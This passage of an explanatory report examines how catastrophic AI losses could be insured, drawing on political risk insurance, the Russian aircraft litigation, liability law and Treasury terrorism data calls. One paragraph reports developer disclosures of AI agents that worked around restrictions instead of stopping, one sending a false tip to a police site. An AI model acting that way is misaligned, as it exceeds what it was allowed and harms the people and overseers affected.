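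In March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave the insurers permission to appeal the main judgment on every ground they raised, but refused to let them challenge the judge's ruling on interest. It will hear the appeal over five days, and as of April 2026 it had not confirmed a date. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026), the grounds include whether the aircraft were a total loss and whether AerCap first had to show that it could not recover under the airlines' own insurance. According to Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute*, the insurers are understood not to have appealed the finding that the Russian state caused the loss, so the all-risks insurers are out of the case.

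A New York judge reached a similar conclusion in May and August 2026, dismissing claims by two lessors, Aircastle and Avenue, against Swiss Re because their policies excluded war perils. The judge called it "purely speculative" that the airline in Avenue's case might have decided on its own to keep the planes, according to Simpson Thacher (2026), the firm that acted for Swiss Re. In London, another trial opened in autumn 2026 over the insurance that the airlines had arranged. The reinsurers argue that Russian law prevents lessors from claiming on it directly, as Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports. The planes are still flying, and in November 2026 Russia's transport ministry proposed letting the airlines use them until the end of 2028, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026).

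The lessors' policies at least fitted together. AerCap's war-risks section covered losses that its all-risks section excluded because of listed perils. Businesses that use AI have no assurance that their policies fit together this way. If an electricity company's general policy excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI, while its specialist policy covers "errors by an AI agent", neither might cover a loss that arose from generative AI but not from an agent's error. An AI insurer could close this gap as the aviation market does, by promising to cover exactly what the general policy's exclusion removes.

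### Who would be legally liable for an AI catastrophe?

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so what a developer's policy paid would depend on the law as well as on the policy's wording.

In the United States that law is mostly state tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A victim who sues over a defective product sometimes doesn't have to prove carelessness, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Courts also often refuse compensation to people who lost money without suffering injury or property damage. After the regional blackout in the earlier example, the owner of a cold store full of spoiled food would have a better case than a shop that only lost a week's sales.

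*Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) shows how far courts may limit claims of this kind. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building and sued the electricity company, Con Edison. The state's highest court ruled that the company owed him no duty because the landlord, not the tenant, bought the electricity for the stairs. It ruled this way even though a jury in another case had already found the company grossly negligent. An AI developer would be one step further removed from the tenant than Con Edison was.

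The European Union has made claims easier for some victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. But the directive covers only individuals, for injury and for damage to their private property or data. After the blackout, a family could claim for a ruined freezer, but a factory that stopped for three weeks would have to rely on other national law. The EU also dropped plans for a separate directive on AI liability. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) sees these reforms and related academic proposals as a gradual move towards liability without fault, but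 notes that the debate remains mostly national while the harms can cross borders.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer's December 2026 article "The strongest AI bills yet". This liability rule seems to fit an agent that goes wrong by itself better than a model that does exactly what a criminal asks.

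### Critical AI Occurrences

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes a more complete proposal, which borrows from the rules for nuclear power. It would create a special category, the Critical AI Occurrence, for events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. The criteria might include the amount of damage, how the system failed, the type of threat (such as biological or nuclear weapons) and whether the event hit critical infrastructure. Ordinary law would still govern everything else.

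For these events the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Under strict liability, the blackout's victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Under exclusive liability, they could claim only from the developer, and the electricity companies would owe nothing. Trout favors this because the developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply, especially as models act with less supervision. Exclusivity also spares insurers from paying for one event through dozens of policies and lawsuits. The objection is that it would also protect an electricity company that ignored the developer's warnings.

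The limit caps the total that the developer could owe. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above about $200 billion would probably not make developers any more careful, though it might make them do less. Even without a cap, bankruptcy limits what a company can pay. Trout would therefore set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own funds and require it to carry insurance.

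Strict liability would shorten the arguments about fault, but four difficulties would remain.

**Causation.** Victims would still have to show that the model started the blackout, rather than a storm or a faulty switch. Software can record each agent's actions, which might give investigators better evidence than the letters and phone messages the London judge used to reconstruct the Russian airlines' motives. But records show what an agent did more readily than why. Trout's exclusive liability would remove the need to divide blame between the developer and the electricity company. It would also give a company that wanted to escape liability a strong reason to argue that the event was a Critical AI Occurrence.

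If a criminal group used a model to shut down hospitals, the developer could argue under ordinary American tort law that the group's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Whether that argument succeeded would often depend on how foreseeable the crime was. Trout's list of possible criteria includes biological and nuclear threats, which suggests that the category could include misuse, but the proposal does not specify how a criminal's part would affect the developer's liability. An insurer could reduce the risk of a dispute by stating in the contract whether misuse is covered or excluded.

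Many property and liability policies exclude war, and a state can attack through software without declaring one. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military. New Jersey courts ruled that the war exclusion, written with traditional warfare in mind, did not apply. Lloyd's has since required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. If insurers put a similar exclusion in an AI developer's policy, it could remove cover for one of the worst scenarios, in which a state's hackers use the developer's model to attack infrastructure. Political risk insurers instead sell cover for war as a named peril. An AI insurer could do the same, and the Russian aircraft case suggests that the liability and war covers should then share one definition of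 war.

**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter it. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly liable, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is too. Under exclusive developer liability, it would also be unclear who the developer is once someone else has retrained the model and removed its safeguards. The original developer can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them, so an insurer could hardly monitor the risk either. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may leave victims with nobody to sue but the last person to change the model.

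### Paying for liability or paying for the event

Insurers could also avoid the question of legal liability by selling policies that pay when a defined event happens, as political risk insurers do. The electricity company, for example, could buy cover for its own losses from a blackout caused by AI. Neither kind of AI policy has a market at catastrophic scale, so both are hypothetical.

| | Mine owner's policy | Developer's liability policy | Electricity company's event policy |
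|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The state seizes the mine | The developer legally owes damages | An AI agent's error causes an outage above a set size |
| Proof | Government act, loss and waiting period | Liability, cause and each victim's loss | The outage and its cause |
| Amount | Book value, up to $90 million | Damages, up to the limit | Repair costs and lost income, or a fixed sum |
| Who decides | Arbitrators | Courts, unless the parties settle | An investigator named in the policy |
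| Who gets the money | The owner | The victims | The electricity company |

The event policy should pay sooner than a liability policy. AerCap lost its aircraft in March 2022, won its judgment in June 2025 and was still waiting for the appeal in 2026, even though it was claiming for its own property. Courts would need longer to decide what a developer owed to millions of people.

But a fixed trigger can leave a large loss uncovered. Suppose the policy pays $500 million if an AI error cuts off power to a million customers for at least 72 hours, and engineers restore it after 70. The company gets nothing, however large its losses. The insurer could avoid disputes over whether AI caused the outage by covering any outage of that size, but the premium would then have to reflect the risk of storms as well. An event policy also compensates only the company that bought it, so the households and factories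 without power would still have to sue, and the developer would still need liability cover.

Trout's proposal falls between the two. Under strict and exclusive liability, victims would need to prove only that a Critical AI Occurrence had happened and that it had caused them a certain amount of loss, which is close to an event trigger. Much would then depend on who decides whether an event qualifies. Private arbitration suits a mine owner and its insurers because they agreed to it, but the victims of a blackout would not have. American nuclear law leaves the comparable decision to a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" and so remove most of the plant owner's defences. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, the commission decided that the event did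 not qualify.

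## How can an insurer set a price without a usable record of losses?

Once the mine's owner and its insurers have agreed which events the policy covers, the insurers have to set a yearly price. A car insurer has records of millions of drivers, so it can calculate how often people of a given age and address crash and what an average crash costs. Nobody has comparable records of how often this government seizes mines like this one, but underwriters still quote a rate, usually about 1% of the policy limit.

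### How underwriters choose a rate

Insurers often adjust a customer's price to its own past claims, a method they call experience rating. It doesn't work for one-off political risk policies, and even a longer record would help little. A mine with a 1% chance of seizure each year would get through ten years untouched about 90% of the time, and a mine with a 5% chance would do so about 60% of the time. Ten years without a seizure therefore give the insurer little idea whether it charged the right price or a fifth of it. Pooling many countries gives it more claims to count, but the average then combines countries with very different risks, such as Norway and Venezuela.

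Underwriters therefore judge each deal separately. In Actuarial Review's *The Mad World of Political Risk Insurance*, brokers and insurers say they ask whether the project is a priority for the host government, buy country risk indices, hire local lawyers and fly out to talk to economists and central bankers. Hobern and Newton add that a surprising number of underwriters have a military background, particularly in intelligence, which also involves guessing a government's intentions from partial evidence.

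Political risk underwriters can start from market prices. They look at what banks charge to do business in the host country and at the price of credit default swaps on its government's debt. A credit default swap pays its buyer if a borrower defaults, and its yearly price, called the spread, is a percentage of the debt it covers. If the spread is 3% and investors expect to get back 40% of their money after a default, a seller of these swaps breaks even when the chance of default is 5% a year, because 5% × 60% = 3%. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers want a profit for bearing the risk. The spread is also an imperfect guide to the risk of seizure, because a government can seize a mine while still paying its bondholders, or default without seizing anything.

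The underwriter then compares the deal with others. According to Hobern and Newton, pricing models in this market serve more to record the underwriter's reasoning and rank risks against each other than to calculate the right rate. Suppose, with invented rates, that the insurer charged 1.2% last year to a port operator in the same country. The mine's owner has less experience, and governments nationalise mines more readily than ports, but the mine has better security and wants a shorter policy. The underwriter might settle on 1.4%. Comparing deals this way keeps prices consistent with each other, but it can't show whether they are all too low, because the ranking would be the same if every rate were half what it should be.

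Insurers also adjust a policy's terms when they are unsure of the risk. Lila Rymer of the insurer Beazley told Actuarial Review that in a fairly benign country it would consider longer policies, larger limits and a broader range of industries. In a more challenging country, it might offer shorter policies and smaller limits, and accept only experienced clients. An insurer that sells a three-year policy doesn't lose money on it by misjudging the country's politics in year eight.

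Competition also affects the price. In 2017 Hobern and Newton found that rates seemed lower than ever, although people thought political risk was growing. Insurers wanted the business because political losses are mostly unrelated to the other risks they carry. The same thing seems to be happening again. In the broker WTW's *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025*, Simpson (2026) expects credit and political risk claims to rise over the next one to two years while prices soften. The market rate therefore partly reflects how many insurers want the business, and an AI insurer that adopted the 1% rate would be copying the effect of that competition too.

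### What the price has to cover

A premium has to pay for the claims the insurer expects, for the capital behind the policy and for running costs. As a formula:

P = pL(1 − r) + kC + e

P is the yearly premium, p is the chance of a claim in a year, L is the limit, and r is the share of a payment that the insurer later recovers. C is the capital the insurer holds for the policy, k is the yearly return investors want on that capital, and e is expenses. For simplicity, the formula treats every claim as a payment of the full limit and ignores the years an insurer may wait for a recovery.

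An illustrative policy has a $100 million limit and a 1% chance of a claim. The insurer's cost of capital is 10%, and expenses are left out. A political risk insurer might recover half of what it pays in claims and hold $20 million of capital, since its policies in different countries are unlikely to produce claims at the same time. It would charge $0.5 million for claims and $2 million for capital, or $2.5 million in total. An insurer of frontier developers might recover nothing, because it has no foreign government to pursue, and hold the full $100 million, because one defective model could trigger all its policies at once. It would charge $1 million for claims and $10 million for capital, or $11 million in total, which is more than four times as much for the same limit and chance of a claim.

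The table shows the price the insurer should have charged if its estimate of the chance of a claim was ten times too high or ten times too low.

| True yearly chance of a claim | Half recovered, $20m capital | Nothing recovered, $100m capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.05m | $10.1m |
| 1% | $2.5m | $11m |
| 10% | $7m | $20m |

If the true chance of a loss is 10% a year, the political risk insurer's claims average $5 million a year after recoveries, which is twice its premium. It probably also holds too little capital, because it used the same wrong guess to choose its $20 million of capital. The AI insurer's claims average $10 million a year, so its $11 million premium just covers them and its investors earn almost nothing. It can still pay a full claim, though, because it holds capital equal to the whole limit.

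If the true chance is 0.1%, the AI insurer still needs to charge $10.1 million, since nearly all of its price is the cost of capital. Better evidence that AI catastrophes are rare would therefore hardly lower the price, unless insurers also concluded from it that they could safely hold less capital. To conclude that, they would need to know which policies would produce claims together, which they may not be able to learn from a count of past losses.

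The formula also shows that the usual 1% rate assumes the insurer holds little capital against the policy. A $1 million premium on a $100 million limit, with a 1-in-200 chance of a claim and half of it recovered, leaves $750,000 after expected claims. At a 10% cost of capital, that supports only $7.5 million of capital. An OPIC vice president told Actuarial Review that the agency's agreements with host governments, which let it recover what it pays, allowed it to charge rates that private insurers couldn't in places like Liberia and Afghanistan.

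### What political risk insurers know about past losses

The US government programme has left the best public evidence about p, the probability of a loss. *Political Risk Insurance: A New Firm-level Data Set* (Arel-Bundock, Peinhardt and Pond, 2020) covers more than 5,000 insurance contracts from 1961 to 2017, for investments in 162 countries, and matches them with every claim that investors filed. Scholars had often relied on indirect measures of expropriation because firms and governments don't always make losses public. The three researchers ran regressions to see which causes the different perils share and which are distinct, mainly to check that the data behave as existing theories predict. They did not aim for precise estimates of what makes a government act against investors, but the results strengthened their belief that insurance data are useful for studying foreign investment.

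The data set includes contracts that never led to a claim, so a reader can use it to estimate a claim rate. OPIC and DFC paid 311 claims between 1971 and 2024, according to the Center for Global Development. For 5,000 contracts, that is about six claims per hundred. If the average contract lasted ten years, which is a guess, the yearly chance of a claim was about 0.6%. The claims and contracts don't cover exactly the same period, so the estimate is rough, but it is probably within a factor of ten of the truth, and no one can estimate the rate of AI catastrophes with that much confidence.

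Estimating the size of a claim is harder. The agencies paid about $1.06 billion in all, an average of $3.4 million a claim, and the CalEnergy claim alone made up about a fifth of the total. An average calculated the year before OPIC paid that claim would have been far too low.

The rate of claims has not been steady either. By 2014 OPIC had settled 295 claims, nearly seven a year, according to Actuarial Review. If the two counts are comparable, OPIC and DFC paid only about sixteen more in the next ten years. The world may have become safer for American investors, or the agency may have insured less or chosen its projects better, and an underwriter pricing the next decade would want to know which.

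OPIC also explained its decisions in writing. *Reports of Overseas Private Investment Corporation Determinations* (Kantor, Nolan and Sauvant, 2011) collects all of them from 1966 to 2010, including some never published before, with a summary of each. An underwriter can use the two volumes to see how OPIC treated a half-finished seizure or a disputed loss. They are more useful for drafting a policy than for pricing one, and AI liability insurers have no similar collection.

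The commercial market publishes more recent but thinner figures. WTW's clients collected $85.4 million on credit and political risk claims in 2025, the highest total in five years. New losses made up more than 80% of that total, against a five-year average of 53%. According to Simpson, WTW had expected most of the year's claims to be continuing payouts on African government debts. Recamara's *Trade credit claims drop, but severity surges across London market* reports a survey by three London market bodies that counted 136 claims in 2025, down from 185 the year before. Their total value rose by almost $38 million to $438.5 million, so the average claim grew by about half. Most of these losses come from borrowers and buyers who didn't pay, so they help little in pricing expropriation.

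### What the AI records contain

Many AI incidents have been recorded, but counts vary widely. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Harm is appearing first in deepfakes and copyright, while businesses that only deploy AI, the customers most brokers serve, hardly appear in the record yet. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws 1,901 incidents from three public databases, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which maps insurance coverage, uses 3,054. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* counts more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI alone between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times the 249 in the study Sellers reported on.

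Much of the variation comes from different counting rules. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a harmful episode and any later lawsuit or investigation as one incident, while a lawyer might count each suit. The three databases it uses also rely heavily on news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, warns that such collections contain the cases that reached the media, not every case. If a company quietly fixes a fault or pays a customer, the event never enters the databases.

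Court records have a different bias. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with an incident database. Intellectual property accounts for about 29% of the opinions, while the closest category in the database accounts for 0.2% of the incidents. More than a quarter of the incidents involve safety problems, failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the court opinions. People sue when the law gives them a claim worth pursuing, and copyright owners have one more often than people who received bad advice from a chatbot. Trout and colleagues also point out that many cases settle out of court, so even the record of suits is incomplete.

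Insurers' own claims files should be a better source, but AI losses are hard to find in them. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, while AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in the insurer's claims data. Allianz thinks most AI losses are filed under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Most insurers can't yet track them, partly because employees use AI tools without telling anyone. Allianz sells insurance against these risks, but its explanation is plausible. If the electricity company's AI agent trips a switch and a transformer burns, the claims handler may record the loss only as a fire.

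Developers have also begun to publish their own incidents. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". The same month, Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. An insurer would want to know about that incident, even though its cost in a claims database would be about zero.

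The OPIC data is useful because it records the times when nothing went wrong, which all these collections leave out. An insurer that learns of 50 failures by AI agents in power networks can't turn that into a rate unless it also knows whether 200 companies or 20,000 were using such agents. The federal collection of incident data that CSIS proposes would help most if companies also had to report how widely they use AI, what each incident cost, and any near misses.

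### From small incidents to catastrophes

Even a complete record of ordinary failures would not settle whether small incidents predict large ones. Seismologists can roughly estimate how often large earthquakes strike from the many small ones they record, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude.

Nobody knows whether AI losses follow such a pattern, and a small error in the slope would greatly change how often insurers expect the largest losses. Suppose they recorded 1,000 AI losses a year of at least $1 million each. They should expect a loss of at least $100 billion once a century if each tenfold increase in size made losses ten times rarer, but about once every three years if it made them only five times rarer.

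Small and large losses may also have different causes. An insurer cannot estimate the chance of a regional blackout from a thousand copyright suits. The agents that worked around restrictions are better evidence, because an agent that did the same inside a power network could cause a blackout, but the insurer would still have to guess how often such behaviour would get past the network's other protections.

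The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. Suppose ten frontier developers have each operated for five years without one. If the true chance were 6% per developer per year, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them had a catastrophe in that time. The AI insurer therefore can't use the record to distinguish an annual chance of 0.1% from one of 5%. Under the formula above, it should charge $10.1 million in the first case and $15 million in the second.

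Records of AI losses also go out of date quickly. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone keeps doubling every four months, then by the time claims data are a year old, the newest agents can finish tasks eight times as long as the agents that caused the losses could. If a lawsuit takes two years to settle, the newest agents can finish tasks 64 times as long. In 2024 RAND asked teams of researchers playing terrorists to plan biological attacks, some of them with a language model's help, and found that the model made little difference. An insurer that relied on this result in 2026 would be basing its prices on models that developers had long since replaced.

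Political records can also go out of date overnight, for example after a coup. But the underwriter can read about the coup in the newspaper and knows roughly what seizures look like, whereas the insurer of a new AI model may not know which new kinds of failure are possible. The AI insurer Armilla considers past claims inherently backward-looking and prices mainly on its own technical evaluation, together with trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. The evaluation resembles the political underwriter's country visit. Like the benchmark model, though, it may show that one company's agent is safer than another's without showing how likely either is to cause a disaster.

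### The Treasury's invented attacks

Terrorism insurers have also had too few losses to base prices on, and the US government has given them a substitute. In 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to sharing very large losses. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly survey, or "data call", of what insurers have sold and how much they could lose. Most insurers have had to answer it since 2017, and the version for larger insurers includes a hypothetical attack.

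The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet as it leaves Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 metres above the ground. The explosion is equivalent to 10 tons of TNT and wrecks eleven data centres and an electricity substation. The form gives the coordinates, the percentage of damage at each distance and the share of nearby workers who die. At the same moment, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. Each insurer must pick the provider whose failure would cost it most. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, half after 36, three quarters after three days and the rest after a week.

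Each insurer then works out what it would owe under the policies it has sold and divides the total among its customers, itself, its reinsurers and the government, according to the programme's rules for sharing losses.

Insurers with at least 99.7% of the larger domestic companies' premiums responded to the U.S. Treasury's 2026 terrorism insurance survey, according to its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Among small insurers, the share was at least 74.1%, down from 86.4% a year earlier. Treasury's official notice, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), exempts small insurers from the part of the survey about a hypothetical attack and the very smallest from the whole survey.

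The answers put insured losses at about $14.6 billion, nearly ten times the $1.5 billion for the previous year's attack in Newark. About $12.9 billion came from cyber policies, mostly because the attack cut off businesses across the country from their cloud services. The plane caused much less insured damage.

| Insurers | Share of eligible premiums, 2025 | Projected loss in Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
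| Larger domestic insurers | 78% | $4.2bn |
| Foreign insurers selling specialist cover | 6% | $5.6bn |
| Captives (insurers that companies set up to insure themselves) | 5% | $4.7bn |
| Small domestic insurers | 11% | Not asked |

Foreign insurers and captives collect 11% of the premiums but would bear 71% of the projected loss. Insurers could not have learned this from past claims, because no attack of this kind has happened.

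In the data call, insurers estimate only how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so the exercise helps with L and C in the formula but not p. For cyber attacks, the Treasury has also used a modelling tool. It built stand-in portfolios of about two million policies from the data of some 60 insurers and ran three kinds of attack through them in 10,000 simulations, including a ransomware attack on an email provider. The results include an average yearly loss, the tool's version of pL, and the chance that losses in a year exceed a given amount. But those chances come from the assumptions of the people who built the tool, so a simulation can organise their judgement but can't replace missing evidence.

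### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Officials would write a detailed scenario every year, and insurers would estimate the losses.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has thought of. An insurer that uses only its records can account for only the first group. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group into the second. Underwriters need such a description of an event before they can put a meaningful probability and cost on it. The paper's model starts from a standard one in insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a steady rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate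 multiplied by the average size, so one event every 50 years with an average loss of $5 billion means $100 million a year.

The model also suggests that the people who write the scenarios should work independently of the people who price them, and that teams should work on several kinds of catastrophe at once. Each scenario should include causes and possible countermeasures as well as the damage. For example, a scenario in which AI agents black out a region might show that electricity companies could prevent most of the harm by keeping a manual override, which would be useful to know even if every loss estimate were wrong.

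Carpenter argues in an August article that private exercises don't go far enough. RAND has run war games in which people lose control of an AI system, but nobody turned the outcomes into systematic loss estimates. Lloyd's also runs scenarios, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. By one estimate, the Treasury's 2017 data call involved more than 700 insurers, and the government can compel insurers to answer. Carpenter also expects underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, since insurers would have to explain how a disaster leads to financial losses.

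The terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, a tiny amount compared with the losses it studies. Insurers also spend time on paperwork. The Treasury estimates that its form for foreign insurers takes about 57 hours to complete. If 700 companies each spent that long, the total would be about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for twenty people.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes are much harder to predict than terrorist attacks. They could be global, and one could set off others, so the exercise might have to grow until it looked little like the original. They reply that insurers already estimate losses from events such as cloud failures, whatever the cause, and that nobody can judge the idea until someone tries it. This is reasonable for the blackout, since the cost of losing power doesn't depend much on whether an AI agent or a storm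 caused it, but it is less convincing for disasters that insurers have never modelled.

Copying the data call unchanged would also leave out legal liability, the loss that matters most here. The Ashburn form excludes it, and the Treasury has left it out of the exercise every year except 2020, because insurers can't reasonably project how people would sue over an attack that someone else committed. Liability made up an estimated 12% of the losses from September 2001, but it would make up all of the losses for a frontier developer's insurer. An AI version would need either a scenario that specifies who is liable and for how much, or several estimates under different legal rules.

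Another difficulty is that the terrorism exercise starts from policies that insurers have already sold. Few insurers have sold AI cover, and many are adding exclusions, so a survey of AI policies alone might produce a small and misleading total. But the survey could include every policy that might cover an AI loss, even those that don't mention AI. It would then give regulators their first estimate of silent AI exposure, which may be its most useful result in the first few years.

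The answers would also depend heavily on whoever wrote the scenario. In the Ashburn case, the Treasury specifies that the cloud returns within a week, and the insurers only calculate the losses from a week's outage. Nobody knows how long a failure would last or how far it would spread in an AI catastrophe. If officials fixed those numbers, 700 insurers could return very similar estimates that all rested on one guess, and their agreement would falsely look like evidence. Officials could instead leave the duration open and ask insurers for a range and a probability, as *Dark Speculation* recommends, though answering would take far more than 57 hours.

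The government would probably need a new law as well. The terrorism programme covers only acts meant to coerce the public or influence the government. The Treasury could perhaps write a scenario in which terrorists use an AI model to attack a power network, but a blackout that starts with a defective agent falls outside the programme. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly argued in comments to the Treasury that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of what companies want cyber insurance for, and asked for a separate programme (FDD, 2026). Congress could consider such changes before the terrorism programme expires on 31 December 2027. A bill to extend it for seven years is moving through the House with few changes, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

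## How do insurers limit the claims that one event can cause?

In the Treasury's exercise, insurers estimate what one event would cost them under policies they have already sold. An insurer can also set a limit in advance on how much it could owe from one event, and refuse new business once it reaches that limit. Political risk insurers mainly set these limits by country. An AI insurer would first have to work out how to group its policies, since countries would not serve that purpose.

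### Why correlation matters more than the average loss

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year (100 × 1% × $10 million), whether the policies cover unrelated risks or all depend on the same dam.

If the losses are independent, the insurer pays more than four claims only about once in 300 years, so $40 million is enough to pay all claims in at least 99.5% of years. If one event would trigger all 100 policies, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs the whole $1 billion to meet the same 99.5% standard. At the 10% cost of capital used earlier, holding that much would cost $100 million a year, ten times the expected claims.

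Suppose an insurer covers ten projects in each of ten countries. A collapse in one country wipes out all ten projects there but does not affect the other countries.

| 100 policies of $10m | Average correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation | Covers 99.5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | $10m | $40m |
| Ten in each of ten countries | 0.09 | $31m | $100m |
| All fail together | 1 | $99m | $1bn |

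The standard deviation measures how far a typical year strays from the average. It is the square root of the variance, which is:

Variance = N × L² × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of policies, L is the limit on each, and p is the yearly chance of a claim on any one policy. The correlation ρ is 0 if a claim on one policy does not make a claim on another more likely, and 1 if the two claims always happen together.

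Even a small correlation, with ρ at 0.05, raises the standard deviation from $10 million to $24 million. Dividing the same coverage among more policies then hardly helps. If the insurer replaced its 100 policies with 10,000 policies of $100,000 each, the standard deviation would fall from $10 million to $1 million with independent losses, but only from $24 million to $22 million with ρ at 0.05. To reduce the risk much further, the insurer has to find customers whom the same event would not hit.

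### Political losses come in clusters

An insurer's gross loss ratio is the claims it pays divided by the premiums it receives, before it recovers any money. The ratio was about 85% on business that the broker BPL Global placed from 1983 to 2005, but it reached 380% for 1997 and 225% for 1998, when a financial crisis struck Asia and then Russia. A second cluster of claims followed the global crisis of 2008. In the 28 years to September 2011, the broker collected just over $1.3 billion in claims, including more than $625 million on policies placed in 2007 and 2008. Most of these claims concerned unpaid debts, so the figures are stronger evidence of clustering in defaults than in seizures.

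Crises can spread between developing countries because the same banks and funds lend to many of them. When one country defaults, these lenders may cut their lending to the others, to make up for their losses or out of fear. Brian Duperreault, then head of the insurer ACE, observed in Moran's volume that a country with sound policies can suffer when investors lose confidence in a distant one. Its government then runs short of dollars, and may block transfers or cancel contracts it can no longer afford. In the same volume, Motomichi Ikawa of MIGA noted that economic crises were pushing governments that had welcomed foreign investors into actions that caused claims. Indonesia cancelled power plants, and Argentina imposed currency controls.

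A crisis in one country doesn't always spread to others. Vivian Brown of the Berne Union wrote in late 2002 that Argentina's collapse had so far had little effect elsewhere. She thought better economic data had helped investors distinguish between countries and move their money in advance. Many insurers still faced large claims, because Argentina was often the second or third largest country in their portfolios.

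Political risk therefore resembles the middle row of the table, with some extra correlation between countries in bad years.

### A limit for each country

David James, a Lloyd's underwriter, explained in Moran's volume that most political risk underwriters use two ceilings. The risk line is the most they will owe on one project, and the country line is the most they will owe in one country. To set the country line, they assume that the whole country collapses and every policy there pays in full. Suppose one of the phosphate mine's insurers has a risk line of $25 million and a country line of $100 million. It could normally take $25 million of the mine's $90 million limit. But if it already insures $85 million in that country, then however good the mine looks, it can take only $15 million.

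An insurer that expects crises to cross borders can also set a limit for a region. After September 2001, terrorism insurers in London settled on adding up everything they covered within a 500-mile radius.

OPIC's early years show what happens without such limits. When it opened in 1971, it inherited policies that AID, the US foreign aid agency, had sold with little apparent concern for concentration. A 1973 audit by the Comptroller General of the United States, *Management Of Investment Insurance, Loan Guarantees, And Claim Payments*, found that seven countries accounted for 52% of the inherited currency cover, 56% of the expropriation cover and 60% of the war cover. Jamaica alone accounted for nearly 18% of the expropriation cover. OPIC had about $206 million of expropriation cover in force in the Dominican Republic, but its reserve and retained earnings came to only about $150 million.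 If the Dominican government had seized all the investments covered there, OPIC would have had to ask Congress for money.

OPIC responded by limiting new cover in any country that already held more than 10% of its worldwide cover for a peril. The new cover could be worth no more than 1% of the worldwide total, a limit OPIC raised to 2% in 1972. It almost stopped insuring mines, which had made up about a quarter of the business it inherited. For large or sensitive projects, it insured 90% of an equity investment for the first three years and reduced the share to 50% by the seventh. It also signed agreements that let it do business in new countries, including Yemen, Yugoslavia and Romania.

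These changes worked slowly. AID had generally sold 20-year policies that OPIC couldn't cancel, so about three quarters of the inherited cover was due to remain in force at the end of 1985. OPIC's new business was also concentrated. Seven countries accounted for 65% of the expropriation cover and 79% of the war cover, and Korea alone accounted for 26% of the war cover. Investors needed insurance where they were investing, and a rule that still allowed some growth in the popular countries could only partly reduce the concentration.

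DFC, OPIC's successor, also has a concentrated portfolio. In December 2025 it had 83 active insurance projects, and the top ten accounted for more than 80% of the exposure, according to the Center for Global Development. DFC can accept this concentration more easily than a private insurer because it can borrow from the Treasury to pay claims.

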